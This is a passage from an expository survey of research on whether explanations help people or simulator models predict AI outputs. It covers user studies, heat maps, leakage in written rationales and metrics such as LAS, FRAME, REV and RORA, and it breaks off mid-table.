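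*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a simulation task with a decision task. Both used photographs of 24 plates of food and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. For half the plates, the explanation showed four similar plates, and for the other half it listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

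In the first experiment, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw the recommendation alone and 18 had no AI.

| | Predicting the AI | Deciding for oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the AI that showed similar plates | 62% | 37% |
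| Preferred the AI that listed ingredients | 38% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong, with similar plates | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the two tasks. Results from the simulation task also did not indicate that similar plates would help people catch the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

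They suggest that people in a simulation task have to study the explanation to answer, whereas people making a decision can glance at the recommendation and accept it. Participants had found the ingredient lists more demanding, so in the decision task they may have trusted the AI rather than make the effort. In a small follow-up consistent with this, 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which makes it harder to skim. Eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the simulation task.

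The experiments are less damaging to simulation than the title suggests. Over all 24 plates, the two kinds of explanation didn't differ significantly in either experiment, and people scored 64% with both in the simulation task. It was people's stated preferences that reversed, and a researcher can measure prediction without asking about those. The explanations also differed slightly between the experiments, because those in the decision task revealed the AI's answer. And the simulation task had no condition without explanations, so we don't know how much either kind improved prediction. To find out whether larger simulation gains go with better decisions, researchers would need to measure both for many kinds of explanation, which is close to filling in the table that Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined.

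In the apartment-price experiments, the same people predicted the model's prices and made their own estimates. Those who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model best, but on ordinary apartments their own estimates were no closer to the model's prices than those of people who saw an eight-feature model with hidden coefficients. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected the first group to follow the model more closely, which would have made their estimates more accurate.

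### When prediction is the wrong test

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, object to forward simulation more fundamentally. People who use a model at work rarely have to predict its output, because they can see it. Letting them predict it is therefore probably neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to help them make decisions.

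Their own experiment was application-grounded. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed real transactions from an online merchant, 500 in each condition. They measured the share of possible revenue that the merchant would lose through the analysts' wrong decisions, so a missed fraud cost more than a needlessly blocked sale.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
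| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and the model's fraud score | 8.9% | 51 |
| Data, score and a real explanation (three methods) | 9.7–11.6% | 58–67 |
| Data, score and an explanation naming random features | 9.0% | 56 |

The score made the analysts faster. Adding explanations brought no significant improvement in revenue and slowed the analysts down again, although they reported more confidence in their decisions. An earlier study with the same merchant and analysts had found that explanations made decisions more accurate, but even a test with real experts can mislead if it simplifies important parts of the task. That study used equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate transactions, although the real rate of fraud was about 15%, and treated all mistakes as equally costly.

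This is good evidence against assuming that explanations help, but it isn't evidence about simulation, because nobody asked the analysts to predict the model. The explanations might have failed a simulation test too. Because there were only three analysts, the researchers also had to run the conditions one after another, so the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations before they saw the random ones.

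Baer and colleagues accept that success on a simulation task may not carry over to decision-making, but they defend such success as a minimal requirement. If an explanation can't help people predict a model under controlled conditions, where they have only the explanation to rely on, it is unlikely to help them in practice. On this view, a simulation test is like an early laboratory test of a drug, which can justify dropping a candidate but not selling it. A quick test is valuable when the alternative would take weeks of professional analysts' time.

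The requirement may still be too strict for some explanations. The fraud analysts said that explanations helped them see which parts of a transaction to look at. An explanation that only pointed to a suspicious delivery address could help an analyst catch a fraud, even if it didn't help the analyst predict the model's score.

Forward simulation is also sometimes close to the real task. The fraud analysts could see the model's score, but a bank deciding whether to introduce a loan model has no outputs for next year's applicants. It needs to predict how the model will treat them, including kinds of applicant missing from its records.

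## Experiments with people: what an explanation adds to prediction

In 2020, Hase and Bansal turned Doshi-Velez and Kim's two simulation tasks into a controlled experiment. They tested 32 undergraduates in person and chose only students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, because some of the explanations rely on conditional probabilities. They excluded three students and tested ten others a second time on new material, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 predictions.

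The students had to predict the outputs of two neural networks. One classified short excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative, with about 81% accuracy. The other was the income model mentioned earlier, which was about 83% accurate.

### The same questions, before and after

The forward test had four steps:

1. The student studied 16 examples, each with its correct label and the model's output, but without explanations.
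2. The student put the examples away and predicted the model's outputs on 16 or 32 new inputs, depending on the time available.
3. The student went back to the same 16 examples, now with an explanation beside each.
4. The student put the examples away again and predicted the same new inputs a second time.

The counterfactual test had no separate learning phase. The student saw an input with its correct label and the model's output, next to an edited version of the input, and predicted the model's output on the edited version. After 16 or 32 inputs, the student went through them all again with explanations of the model's outputs on the original inputs.

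A program made the edits by changing one to three entries in an income record at random, or by swapping a few words in a review for related ones. Some results read oddly. For example, the program changed "rich with human events" in a film review to "vibrant with devoid events". Hase and Bansal kept such inputs because the model has to give some output on them too.

### What the controls rule out

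In the forward test, Hase and Bansal withheld explanations of the test items, whereas three earlier studies had shown people explanations of the items they were predicting. The counterfactual test didn't need this rule because its explanations are of the original input, and people already know the model's output for that input.

They also chose the items so that the model was wrong on half of them. A student who ignored the model and judged every review correctly would therefore score 50% instead of about 80%. In the counterfactual test, half the edits changed the model's output, so always answering "same as before" also scores 50%. But mistakes make up half of the test and less than a fifth of the model's normal output, so the gain in everyday use could differ.

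Students who worked with reviews all got the same reviews, and those who worked with income records all got the same records, so no method could look good just because its students got easy items. The items also stayed the same between the two rounds. Reusing items made the comparison fairer, but it also made it less precise because each additional student only added predictions about the same few items.

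The round without explanations served as the baseline. It was needed because a student can already learn a lot about the model from sixteen examples with its outputs.

### Five methods and two reliable gains

Each student worked with one of five kinds of explanation. LIME lists five features with their weights. Anchor, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Anchors* (2018), gives a rule that is enough to determine the output. For example, if a review contains both "not" and "bad", a model may almost always answer "positive", whatever the other words are. Prototype uses a network that classifies each input by its closest match among a set of typical cases, and shows the student that match. Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that turn the input into a similar one with the opposite output. Composite combines the other four.

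The table gives the simulation gains in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The columns for reviews and income records cover the same responses as the columns for the two tests, grouped differently.

| Method | Reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | **11.3 ± 8.8** | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
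| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only the two gains in bold are statistically significant, and I'd treat even those as tentative. If no explanation helped anybody, about one of the twenty comparisons would still be significant by chance, and neither result (p = 0.014 and p = 0.032) would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. But the intervals are so wide that the other methods may also help. On reviews, the true effect of Composite could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 15.

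In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues object that the students always worked without explanations first, so they might have improved through practice alone. In the forward test, the five gains average almost zero, so practice can't have helped much unless the explanations made the students' predictions worse. In the counterfactual test, all five gains were positive, averaging about 6 points, but the experiment can't show how much of this came from seeing the same questions twice.

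Individual items help show when an explanation is useful. The model classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment", which LIME had listed as the main positive words, so a student could infer that the output would stay positive. Among the students with LIME or Prototype explanations, three out of six got this item right before seeing the explanations and five out of six got it right afterwards.

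The explanations failed on the review containing the phrase "human events". It began by calling the film "bittersweet", and according to Anchor, this word was enough for a positive output. The edited version said "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied and students learned nothing from it about the new output, which was negative. LIME's five words all had tiny weights, although the edits had replaced three of them. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers were right after students saw the explanations.

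### Ratings of the explanations

The students also rated explanations from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" LIME and Composite got the highest average ratings on both kinds of data. LIME's high rating on income records fits its measured gain there. But Composite averaged 5.1 on the same records, even though its gain was 0.3 points.

Hase and Bansal then checked whether students who rated an explanation highly were more likely to predict the model's output on the edited input correctly. On income records, raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points, and the range for reviews was almost the same. The experiment therefore found no evidence that ratings track the results of a simulation test, which anyone would need before using ratings in its place, though it doesn't prove that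 ratings are uninformative.

### When people may decline to answer

Anchor's small gains are surprising because Ribeiro and colleagues had reported excellent results for it. They tested 26 students, partly on the same income data. The students first saw ten of the model's predictions without explanations, then one explanation, then a second, and at each stage they predicted the model's output on ten test items. The researchers told them to predict only if they were very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". They measured precision, the share of correct predictions among the items a student answered.

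The last column of the table below multiplies the two before it, which gives the approximate share of all items that students predicted correctly.

| Explanations seen (income data) | Items answered | Precision | Correct out of all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 54.8% | 44% |
| One LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 61% |
| One anchor | 43.1% | 100% | 43% |
| Two LIME | 78.5% | 89.9% | 71% |
| Two anchors | 62.3% | 87.4% | 54% |

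After one anchor, the students were never wrong, but they answered fewer than half of the items. With LIME, they got more items right in total. If they had been forced to guess on the remaining items and got half of those right, anchors would have led by 72% to 66% after one explanation, and LIME would have led by 81% to 73% after two.

Hase and Bansal made students answer every item because scoring by precision alone favours explanations that apply to very few cases. This difference in scoring probably explains much of the disagreement. Ribeiro and colleagues also picked test items at random, without balancing them by whether the model was right.

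There is still a good argument for their measure. People who are often confident about a model and often mistaken can hardly claim to understand it. A loan officer is in a better position knowing that the model rejects everyone below some credit score, and admitting to not knowing about anyone else, than guessing about everyone. Students also made predictions faster with anchors, taking 13 seconds per prediction after one explanation, compared with 28.5 seconds with LIME. A simulation test could record all of this by asking for a prediction on every item and the person's confidence in it.

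### Learning from examples alone

If people can learn to predict a model from its past outputs, an explanation may add little. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, studied a model that answers questions about photographs by choosing from 1,000 possible answers. Each of 280 online workers got a single question, such as "Is it raining?", and 100 photographs. They practised on 50 photographs and were tested on the other 50. Some predicted the model's exact answer, which is forward simulation, and others predicted whether it would answer correctly.

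Workers who got no feedback during practice predicted the model's exact answer 21% of the time. Those who were shown the model's real answer after each practice guess reached 51%. Always giving the model's most common answer to the question would have scored 31%, so they had learned more than which answer was most common. Feedback also raised accuracy by 13 points when workers predicted whether the model would be right.

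The explanations did not significantly improve people's performance on either task. They included bars showing the model's confidence in its top five answers (without the answers themselves) and two kinds of heat map marking the important parts of the photograph. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried showing the explanations during practice, the test or both.

Hase and Bansal wrote that no earlier study had compared explained examples with the same examples unexplained, but the workers who got feedback without explanations come close to such a comparison group. The result is also stronger than the usual failed forward test, because in some conditions people could look at the explanation while predicting.

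The likely reason is that feedback revealed the model's habits and the heat maps didn't. The model tended to answer "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the photograph showed, and a worker could notice this in a few minutes. A heat map over the sky would show where the evidence was, but not which answer the model drew from it. Heat maps may even encourage false theories. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

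### Heat maps that do help

Colin and colleagues got better results from heat maps with a different design. Their participants, recruited online, each saw only one kind of explanation or none, which removed the practice problem. Each of the three rounds had five training images and seven test images. The test images had no heat maps, but participants could look back at the training images instead of relying on memory.

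The researchers measured usefulness as a ratio:

utility = accuracy after training with explanations ÷ accuracy after training without them

A value of 1 means the explanations made no difference. For the invented loan reader who went from 70% to 85%, utility would be 0.85 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.21.

Unlike Hase and Bansal's study, this one gave one group of participants a control explanation, a map of whatever stands out visually in the image, independent of the model. If any colourful map helped by making people pay more attention, the control map would have helped too.

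The explained models sorted three pairs of categories. The table gives average accuracies over the three rounds, with the best of the six methods in each case.

| Task | No explanation | Best method | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62% | 82% (Grad-CAM) | 1.34 |
| Two plant families, from leaves | 75% | 85% (SmoothGrad) | 1.13 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 60% | 60% (Saliency) | 1.00 |

The control map scored 0.95 on the husky task, slightly worse than no explanation, so the gain there came from the information in the real maps. The model had misclassified half of the images in the husky and fox tasks, as in Hase and Bansal's experiment. None of the methods helped on the fox task.

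Colin and colleagues had trained the husky model on biased photographs, so it relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and largely ignored the animal. Few people would guess this, but after seeing a few heat maps centred on the snow, they can state the rule in one sentence and apply it to any new photograph. With foxes, a heat map may highlight the ears of both species without showing what about the ears matters. In line with this, heat maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two categories looked alike. The disagreement between Colin and colleagues and Chandrasekaran and colleagues is therefore smaller than it seems, since heat maps also failed in Colin and colleagues' experiments when people needed to know more than where to look.

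### How much people have to remember

Some of Hase and Bansal's students said they had trouble remembering what they had learned by the time they had to predict. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim measured how much this matters. They had 340 online participants predict how a network would classify either wines or mushrooms. Some participants learned from a decision tree that imitated the network, others from a list of weights or a mixture of the two. Participants could see the explanation in some trials but not in others.

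Participants predicted 79% of the mushrooms and 75% of the wines correctly when they could see the tree, and 64% of each when it was hidden. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. Many people seem to have reduced the weights to a rough impression, such as "a high alcohol value counts towards type 2", which is easier to remember than a chain of thresholds. A forward test that hides the explanations will therefore underrate those that people would normally keep in front of them. But showing them changes what the test measures, because people can follow an explanation without learning anything about the network. The tree agreed with the network on 90% of the items, so someone could score 90% just by following its branches.

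Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, tried to remove the memory problem for text. They gave 173 participants a model that distinguishes genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are poor at this (about 60% correct), so they can't predict the model well by judging the reviews themselves. Participants saw a test review after every two training reviews, which left little time to forget. During training, they could also edit a review and watch the model's output change, and each participant saw its outputs on 225 different texts on average.

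Participants still learned very little about predicting the model. For a model based on BERT, a neural network for language, they predicted the output correctly 57.1% of the time without explanations, 56.4% with LIME, and 56.6% with integrated gradients, another attribution method. Arora and colleagues also tested a linear model that simply adds up a weight for each word. Even with those weights highlighted in the training reviews, participants scored 54.5%, compared with 53.1% without them.

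This agrees with Hase and Bansal's results on movie reviews and suggests that poor memory isn't the only cause. LIME may have helped with income records and not with reviews because every income record has the same few fields, so what a student learns from one record applies to the next. A text classifier may draw on hundreds of words, and each local explanation covers only those in one review.

### Finding a change and predicting its effect

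Hase and Bansal also changed what counterfactual simulation means. Doshi-Velez and Kim had wanted people to find a change that produces a desired output. Hase and Bansal chose the change themselves and asked people for the resulting output, which they said scales more easily than asking people to invent edits. Doshi-Velez and Kim had allowed for "related variants", and had already used a similar task in the alien experiments with Lage and colleagues in 2019.

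Finding a change that would alter a model's decision and predicting the effect of a given change are different skills. A loan officer who knows only that late payments matter a great deal can suggest a clean payment record to almost every rejected applicant and will often be right, but would not know what happens if an applicant moves to another postcode. Someone else may correctly predict the effect of a change that a researcher points out, but never have thought of that change themselves.

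Arora and colleagues tested something close to the original task. After guessing the model's output on a review, participants had three minutes to edit the text so that the model became less confident or switched its answer. They weren't allowed to change what the review conveyed about the hotel. The researchers also trained a simple linear model to imitate the BERT model. They showed one group the 20 words that counted most towards "genuine" in the linear model and the 20 that counted most towards "fake", and highlighted words in each training review by their weights. The group saw neither the lists nor the highlights during the test.

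| BERT model | Correct predictions | Test reviews switched |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Word lists and highlights from the linear model | 55.7% | 31.6% |

The group with the word lists switched the model's answer more than twice as often as the group without explanations, but predicted it no better. Knowing a few words that push the model one way can be enough to switch its answer, but predicting the answer also requires weighing those words against everything else in the review. If Arora and colleagues had measured only prediction, they would have concluded that the word lists were useless.

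Rawshan, Wang and Lim also used the original task, and found that success depends on how well the explanation matches the model near the point where the model's output changes. Participants had to change one property of a wine so that the network's classification switched. Those who had learned from weights succeeded 44% of the time, and those who had learned from the tree 27%. The tree gave exact thresholds, and people who learned from it tended to make smaller changes. But crossing a threshold in the tree may not be enough to switch the network's classification, and in the researchers' simulations of participants, changes that went further past the threshold succeeded more often.

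## Explanations in words that give the answer away

An explanation written as a sentence usually makes the model's decision clear, while a list of weights or a heat map may not. "Two recent late payments suggest that she would struggle to repay" doesn't mention the output, but anyone who reads it can tell that the loan model rejected the applicant, even without seeing her application. "The answer is reject" would reveal the decision just as well. If readers see such sentences beside the applications whose outcomes they have to predict, they will score close to 100%, whether or not the sentences explain the decision.

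Hase and Bansal's forward test avoided this problem by hiding the explanations of the test items. But people usually want to know whether a written rationale explains the decision it comes with, and hiding the rationale makes that hard to test. Hase and colleagues therefore left the explanation in view and tried to correct for leakage afterwards.

### Two collections of human explanations

Most of this research uses two datasets. The larger one, *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), adds explanations to SNLI, an existing set of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Each pair is labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral, depending on whether one sentence (the premise) implies the other (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. *NILE* (2020), which describes a system that generates such explanations, reports that the premises came from image captions and that paid workers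 wrote a hypothesis to fit each label.

Camburu's workers saw each pair with its correct label, highlighted the words that mattered and then wrote an explanation. One premise was "An adult dressed in black holds a stick", and the hypothesis was that an adult is walking away empty-handed. A worker explained the contradiction by writing "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed".

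The other dataset is CoS-E, which Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. It adds human explanations to CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that require everyday knowledge. *Situated Natural Language Explanations* (2023) gives its size as 10,962 questions. Hase and colleagues used an earlier version with about 9,500 questions because roughly a fifth of the explanations in the later version were repeated sentences unrelated to the question.

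In both datasets, people explained the correct answer without seeing a model. Researchers nevertheless compared models' explanations with theirs, usually using BLEU, a score based on how many short word sequences a text shares with reference texts. Camburu and colleagues had already found BLEU unreliable for this purpose. One person's explanations scored 22.51 against those of two others, and their model's scored 22.40, so by this measure the model was about as good as a person. But when they read the model's explanations for 80 pairs it had labelled correctly, they judged only about 35% of them correct. Measures of resemblance also couldn't fairly grade a model's explanation when the model had given a different answer from the one people were explaining.

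In the same study, a network given only the explanation, without either sentence, predicted the correct label 96.83% of the time. Grammar partly explains this. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, point out that explanations of the form "A is a B" go with entailment, and "A is not a B" with contradiction. Camburu and colleagues had replaced the most formulaic explanations, about 11% of the total, but the rest still revealed the label.

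A written explanation can support a label without giving it away. For example, "A woman is a person" explains why "A woman is in the park" implies that a person is in the park, but it explains equally well why the same premise contradicts "There is no person in the park". A reader needs both the premise and the hypothesis to tell which label the explanation supports.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

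Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault. By their estimate, human explanations leak about 85% of the time in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI, and a measure that penalized all of them would be useless. But a simulator can predict an output correctly because the input makes it obvious, because the explanation states it, or because the explanation gives information about the input that implies the output. They wanted to credit explanations only in the third case.

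The first step is to calculate the simulation gain, which removes the credit due to the input by comparing predictions made from the input and explanation together with predictions made from the input alone. Each item scores +1 if adding the explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it turns a right prediction into a wrong one, and 0 otherwise.

To deal with leakage, the simulator also predicts the output from the explanation alone. If this prediction is correct, the explanation counts as leaking. Hase and colleagues then work out the average gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and take the midpoint of the two averages. With *c* equal to 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one,

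LAS₁ = average of (*c* from input and explanation − *c* from input alone) over the leaking items

LAS₀ = the same average over the non-leaking items

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

LAS stands for leakage-adjusted simulatability. The two averages count equally, however many items each contains, so that the larger group doesn't decide the result.

Suppose that the bank's loan model writes a rationale for each of 100 decisions, and 80 of the rationales leak.

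| Rationales | Applicants | Right from the application alone | Right with the rationale as well | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 64 | 80 | +20 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 | 10 | −10 points |
| All | 100 | 76 | 90 | +14 points |

The raw gain is 14 points, but LAS is (20 − 10) ÷ 2 = 5. The rationales that don't reveal the decision make the simulator's predictions worse, but there are so few of them that this barely shows in the raw gain.

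The simulator in the published experiments was T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters, small by current standards. Hase and colleagues trained it on the explained model's outputs, randomly withholding either the input or the explanation so that the same simulator could predict from the input alone, the explanation alone, or both. Without this step, the simulator relied too heavily on the explanations and did badly when it had only the input.

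### How people and four kinds of model scored

Hase and colleagues compared four ways of getting a model to explain its answers. The explanation is written either for a given answer, which they call rationalizing, or from the question alone, which they call reasoning. Either one model writes the explanation and chooses the answer, or a separate model does each task. When separate models are used for rationalizing, one writes an explanation for every possible answer and the other picks an answer based on all the explanations.

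The table gives LAS in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, and the simulator's raw accuracy when it saw the input and the explanation. In the row for people, the simulator had to predict the label people had chosen.

| Who explains | LAS, e-SNLI | Accuracy | LAS, CoS-E | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 ± 2.0 | 98.4% | 14.7 ± 3.8 | 90.1% |
| One model, reasoning | −15.8 ± 1.8 | 93.7% | −7.1 ± 3.6 | 81.1% |
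| One model, rationalizing | 4.3 ± 4.1 | 99.97% | −1.3 ± 4.0 | 92.3% |
| Separate models, reasoning | 0.6 ± 0.9 | 93.9% | 3.8 ± 1.8 | 82.2% |
| Separate models, rationalizing | 6.7 ± 4.5 | 99.8% | 10.3 ± 3.4 | 88.5% |

All four systems answered the questions about as accurately as a T5 model that gave no explanations, so task accuracy doesn't explain the differences in LAS. BLEU would not have revealed these differences, since the systems' BLEU scores on e-SNLI all fell between 19.4 and 20.9, while their LAS ranged over more than 22 points.

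A negative LAS means that, averaged over the two groups, the simulator predicts the model less well after reading the explanation. This can happen even when raw accuracy is high. With explanations from the single reasoning model, the simulator predicted 93.7% of the outputs on e-SNLI, yet LAS was about −16 because the non-leaking explanations tended to mislead it. This model writes its explanation without access to its answer, so the explanation can easily point to a different one.

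Human explanations can mislead too. One question in CoS-E asks when people buy more products, and the options are "economic boom", "disagreements" and "being able to use". The person's answer was "economic boom", but the full explanation was "being able to use". The simulator was right before it saw the explanation and wrong afterwards, so this item scored −1.

With separate models, reasoning explanations tended to leak on questions where the simulator could already guess the output, so they added little. Rationalizing explanations had higher LAS on both datasets, which is unsurprising because text written to support a given answer usually points to it. Their higher scores therefore don't show that the model reached its answers for the reasons it gave.

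Hase and colleagues conclude that their best system does about as well as people, but their data are only consistent with this and don't establish it. When they retrained everything with two other random seeds, the ranking mostly held, but the single reasoning model's score on e-SNLI was −5.6 and −4.7 instead of −15.8. When they used RoBERTa-Large as the simulator, human explanations on e-SNLI scored −1.1 instead of 4.3, and the interval for the best system widened to 4.7 ± 9.7. Scores on the two datasets also aren't comparable, because they depend on how hard each task is.

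### When nearly everything leaks

If 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% determine half of LAS, so each of them has about 32 times the weight of a leaking one, which is why the intervals are wide. On e-SNLI, the simulator made about three mistakes in 9,824 predictions when it read the single rationalizing model's explanations, so almost all of those explanations must have leaked. The resulting score was 4.3, but the true value could plausibly be close to zero or above 8.

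Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) describe two extreme cases in *Evaluating Explanations*. If every explanation leaks, LAS is undefined, because one of its averages has no items. If all but one leak, LAS can be high even though the explanations are trivial. Suppose 99 of the bank's 100 rationales say only "approve" or "reject", and they raise the simulator's correct predictions for those applicants from 66 to 99. The gain in the leaking group is 33.3 points. If the last rationale turns a wrong prediction into a right one, LAS is 66.7. If it does the reverse, LAS is −33.3.

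The example also shows a more basic problem with LAS, which still rewards explanations in the leaking group for stating the answer. The adjustment limits that group to half of the score, but it can't distinguish leaking explanations that also have useful content from those that have none.

*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing human explanations of CommonsenseQA answers, taken from a later and better collection than CoS-E, with two substitutes that explained nothing. One combined the question and answer into a statement, and the other gave only the answer. A good measure should score the human explanations highest, but LAS scored them lowest, with 36.5 points against 42.5 for the restatements and 50.6 for the bare answers. On a set of true-or-false questions, the bare answers had no LAS score because they all leaked.

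The leakage indicator is also crude. With three options, a simulator that learns nothing from an explanation will still guess the output a third of the time, and the explanation will then count as leaking. One CoS-E question asks where one is likely to find "not just" a kosher restaurant, and the person answered New York City. The explanation says that the kosher restaurant is not in New York City, but the simulator still picked New York City from the explanation alone, perhaps because it mentions no other option. But this crudeness seems to matter less than the size of the groups. Hase and colleagues recalculated LAS with up to 100 levels of leakage instead of two, and the scores typically changed by less than a point.

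### The bare answer as a test of the measure

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, used the bare answer differently, to check whether scores like these behave sensibly at all. Existing measures, in their view, capture how consistent an explanation is with the model's output, and nothing is more consistent with an output than the output itself. A sound measure of consistency should therefore meet three conditions:

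- It gives its highest score when the explanation is simply the model's output.
- The score stays the same if someone rewords that output, and changes if someone alters its meaning.
- The score for the bare output doesn't depend on how often the explained model is right.

None of the existing measures that Chan and colleagues tested met all three on e-SNLI and two versions of CoS-E. They blame the simulator's pretraining, which gives it general knowledge of language and the world before it is trained to predict the explained model. On e-SNLI, the bare output raised a pretrained simulator's accuracy by only 9 points, compared with 55 points for a simulator trained from scratch. The pretrained one could presumably predict most outputs from the input alone, so the explanation could improve its accuracy only slightly.

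Pretraining the simulator also made the score reflect the model's accuracy as well as the quality of the explanation. The bare output carries the same information whether the model is right or wrong, but its score differed between the two cases by 33 points with the pretrained simulator and by about 2 points without pretraining. Results on the rewording condition were mixed, and another simulator that had learned from correct labels did better on CoS-E.

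People can't unlearn English, so for a test with five human simulators, Chan and colleagues encrypted 50 CoS-E questions by shifting every letter one place along the alphabet ("hello" becomes "ifmmp"). The gain from seeing the bare output rose from 52 to 72 points. Someone who must learn the task from encrypted examples has little to rely on besides the explanation.

An untrained simulator isolates the effect of the explanation, but it is a strange stand-in for a reader, who has general knowledge and opinions about the right answer. FRAME also doesn't solve the leakage problem, because its first condition requires the top score for the kind of explanation that LAS tries to discount. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the bare output reveals very little about anyone's reasoning, and conclude that researchers should look beyond consistency with the output.

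### Counting only new information

LAS compares an explanation with no explanation, whereas *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) compares it with an empty explanation that already contains the answer. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", the empty explanation is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator". A real explanation gets credit only for what it adds to this sentence.

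Two language models do the scoring. One estimates the probability of the answer from the empty explanation, and the other estimates it from the empty and real explanations together:

REV = log P(answer | real and empty explanation) − log P(answer | empty explanation)

If the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the score is about 0.47 with natural logarithms. If it stays at 0.5, the explanation has added nothing and the score is 0. A fall to 0.3 gives about −0.51, which means the explanation doesn't support the answer. Because REV uses probabilities, it can reflect a small improvement that doesn't change the scoring model's choice of answer, whereas LAS for a single item can only be −1, 0 or 1.

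In the tests by Chen and colleagues, LAS gave empty explanations of CommonsenseQA answers quite high scores, while REV gave them low ones. REV scores also showed weaknesses in the standard datasets. Human explanations had an average REV score of 0.79 in the better CommonsenseQA collection but only 0.24 in CoS-E, where model-generated explanations did better, at 0.41. In e-SNLI the human average was 0.08, because so many explanations just assert that A implies B.

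The remaining problem is that the empty explanation contains the answer. If the scoring model can read the answer there, it already gives that answer a probability close to 1, so a real explanation can't raise it much. Jiang and colleagues found that this makes REV unreliable on true-or-false questions. A list of relevant facts scored −0.04, while the sentence "The answer is True" or "The answer is False" scored 0.15.

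Their own method, RORA, is meant to stop the scoring model from relying on leaks. A small, simple model first picks out the words in the explanations that give the answer away. Another model rewrites those words to fit each possible answer, but the answer marked correct stays the same. The scoring model trains on all the versions, and since the rewritten words no longer indicate the answer reliably, it has to rely on the rest of the explanation. On the true-or-false questions, the facts scored 0.115 alone and 0.119 with the answer added, while the answer alone scored 0.038. But the method needs tuning, because a scoring model discouraged too strongly from using unreliable words ignores useful ones as well. RORA also doesn't check whether the facts are true.

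Both methods depart somewhat from simulatability. REV's scoring models learn from correct answers and human explanations, not from the outputs of the model being explained. A high score means that the text gives new support for an answer. Chen and colleagues scored chains of thought from two large models of the time, GPT-3 and LaMDA. GPT-3 averaged 0.92 and LaMDA 0.99, although GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59%. Each model's text mostly supported the answer that followed, whether or not it was right. That support is useful for predicting the model only if the text also helps someone predict answers they haven't seen.

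### Taking the explanations away before the test

Pruthi and colleagues went back to hiding explanations during the test, but replaced the people with a second model, which they call the student. The student learns to imitate the outputs of the explained model, called the teacher, with or without explanations of its training examples. It then predicts the teacher's outputs on new inputs without seeing explanations. The value of the explanations is the student's simulation gain, which is how much training with them improves these predictions.

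They compare this to applicants who study a university's past admission decisions. A committee that gives its actual criteria for each decision helps applicants predict the next one. If it writes only "we received far too many applications", applicants learn only that someone was rejected, which they already knew.

The main experiment used movie reviews, and the explanations were the 10% of words that each method rated most important. To test for leakage, Pruthi and colleagues added a trivial method that highlights the opening words of a review if the model's output is positive and the next stretch of words if it is negative. Anyone who saw these highlights during the test could get a perfect score. The table shows the results for one student trained on 2,000 reviews.

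| Words highlighted in training | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 92.6% |
| Random | 92.4% |
| Trivial code for the output | 88.3% |
| LIME | 92.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 93.6% |
| Attention (weights that the teacher itself gives to words) | 95.2% |

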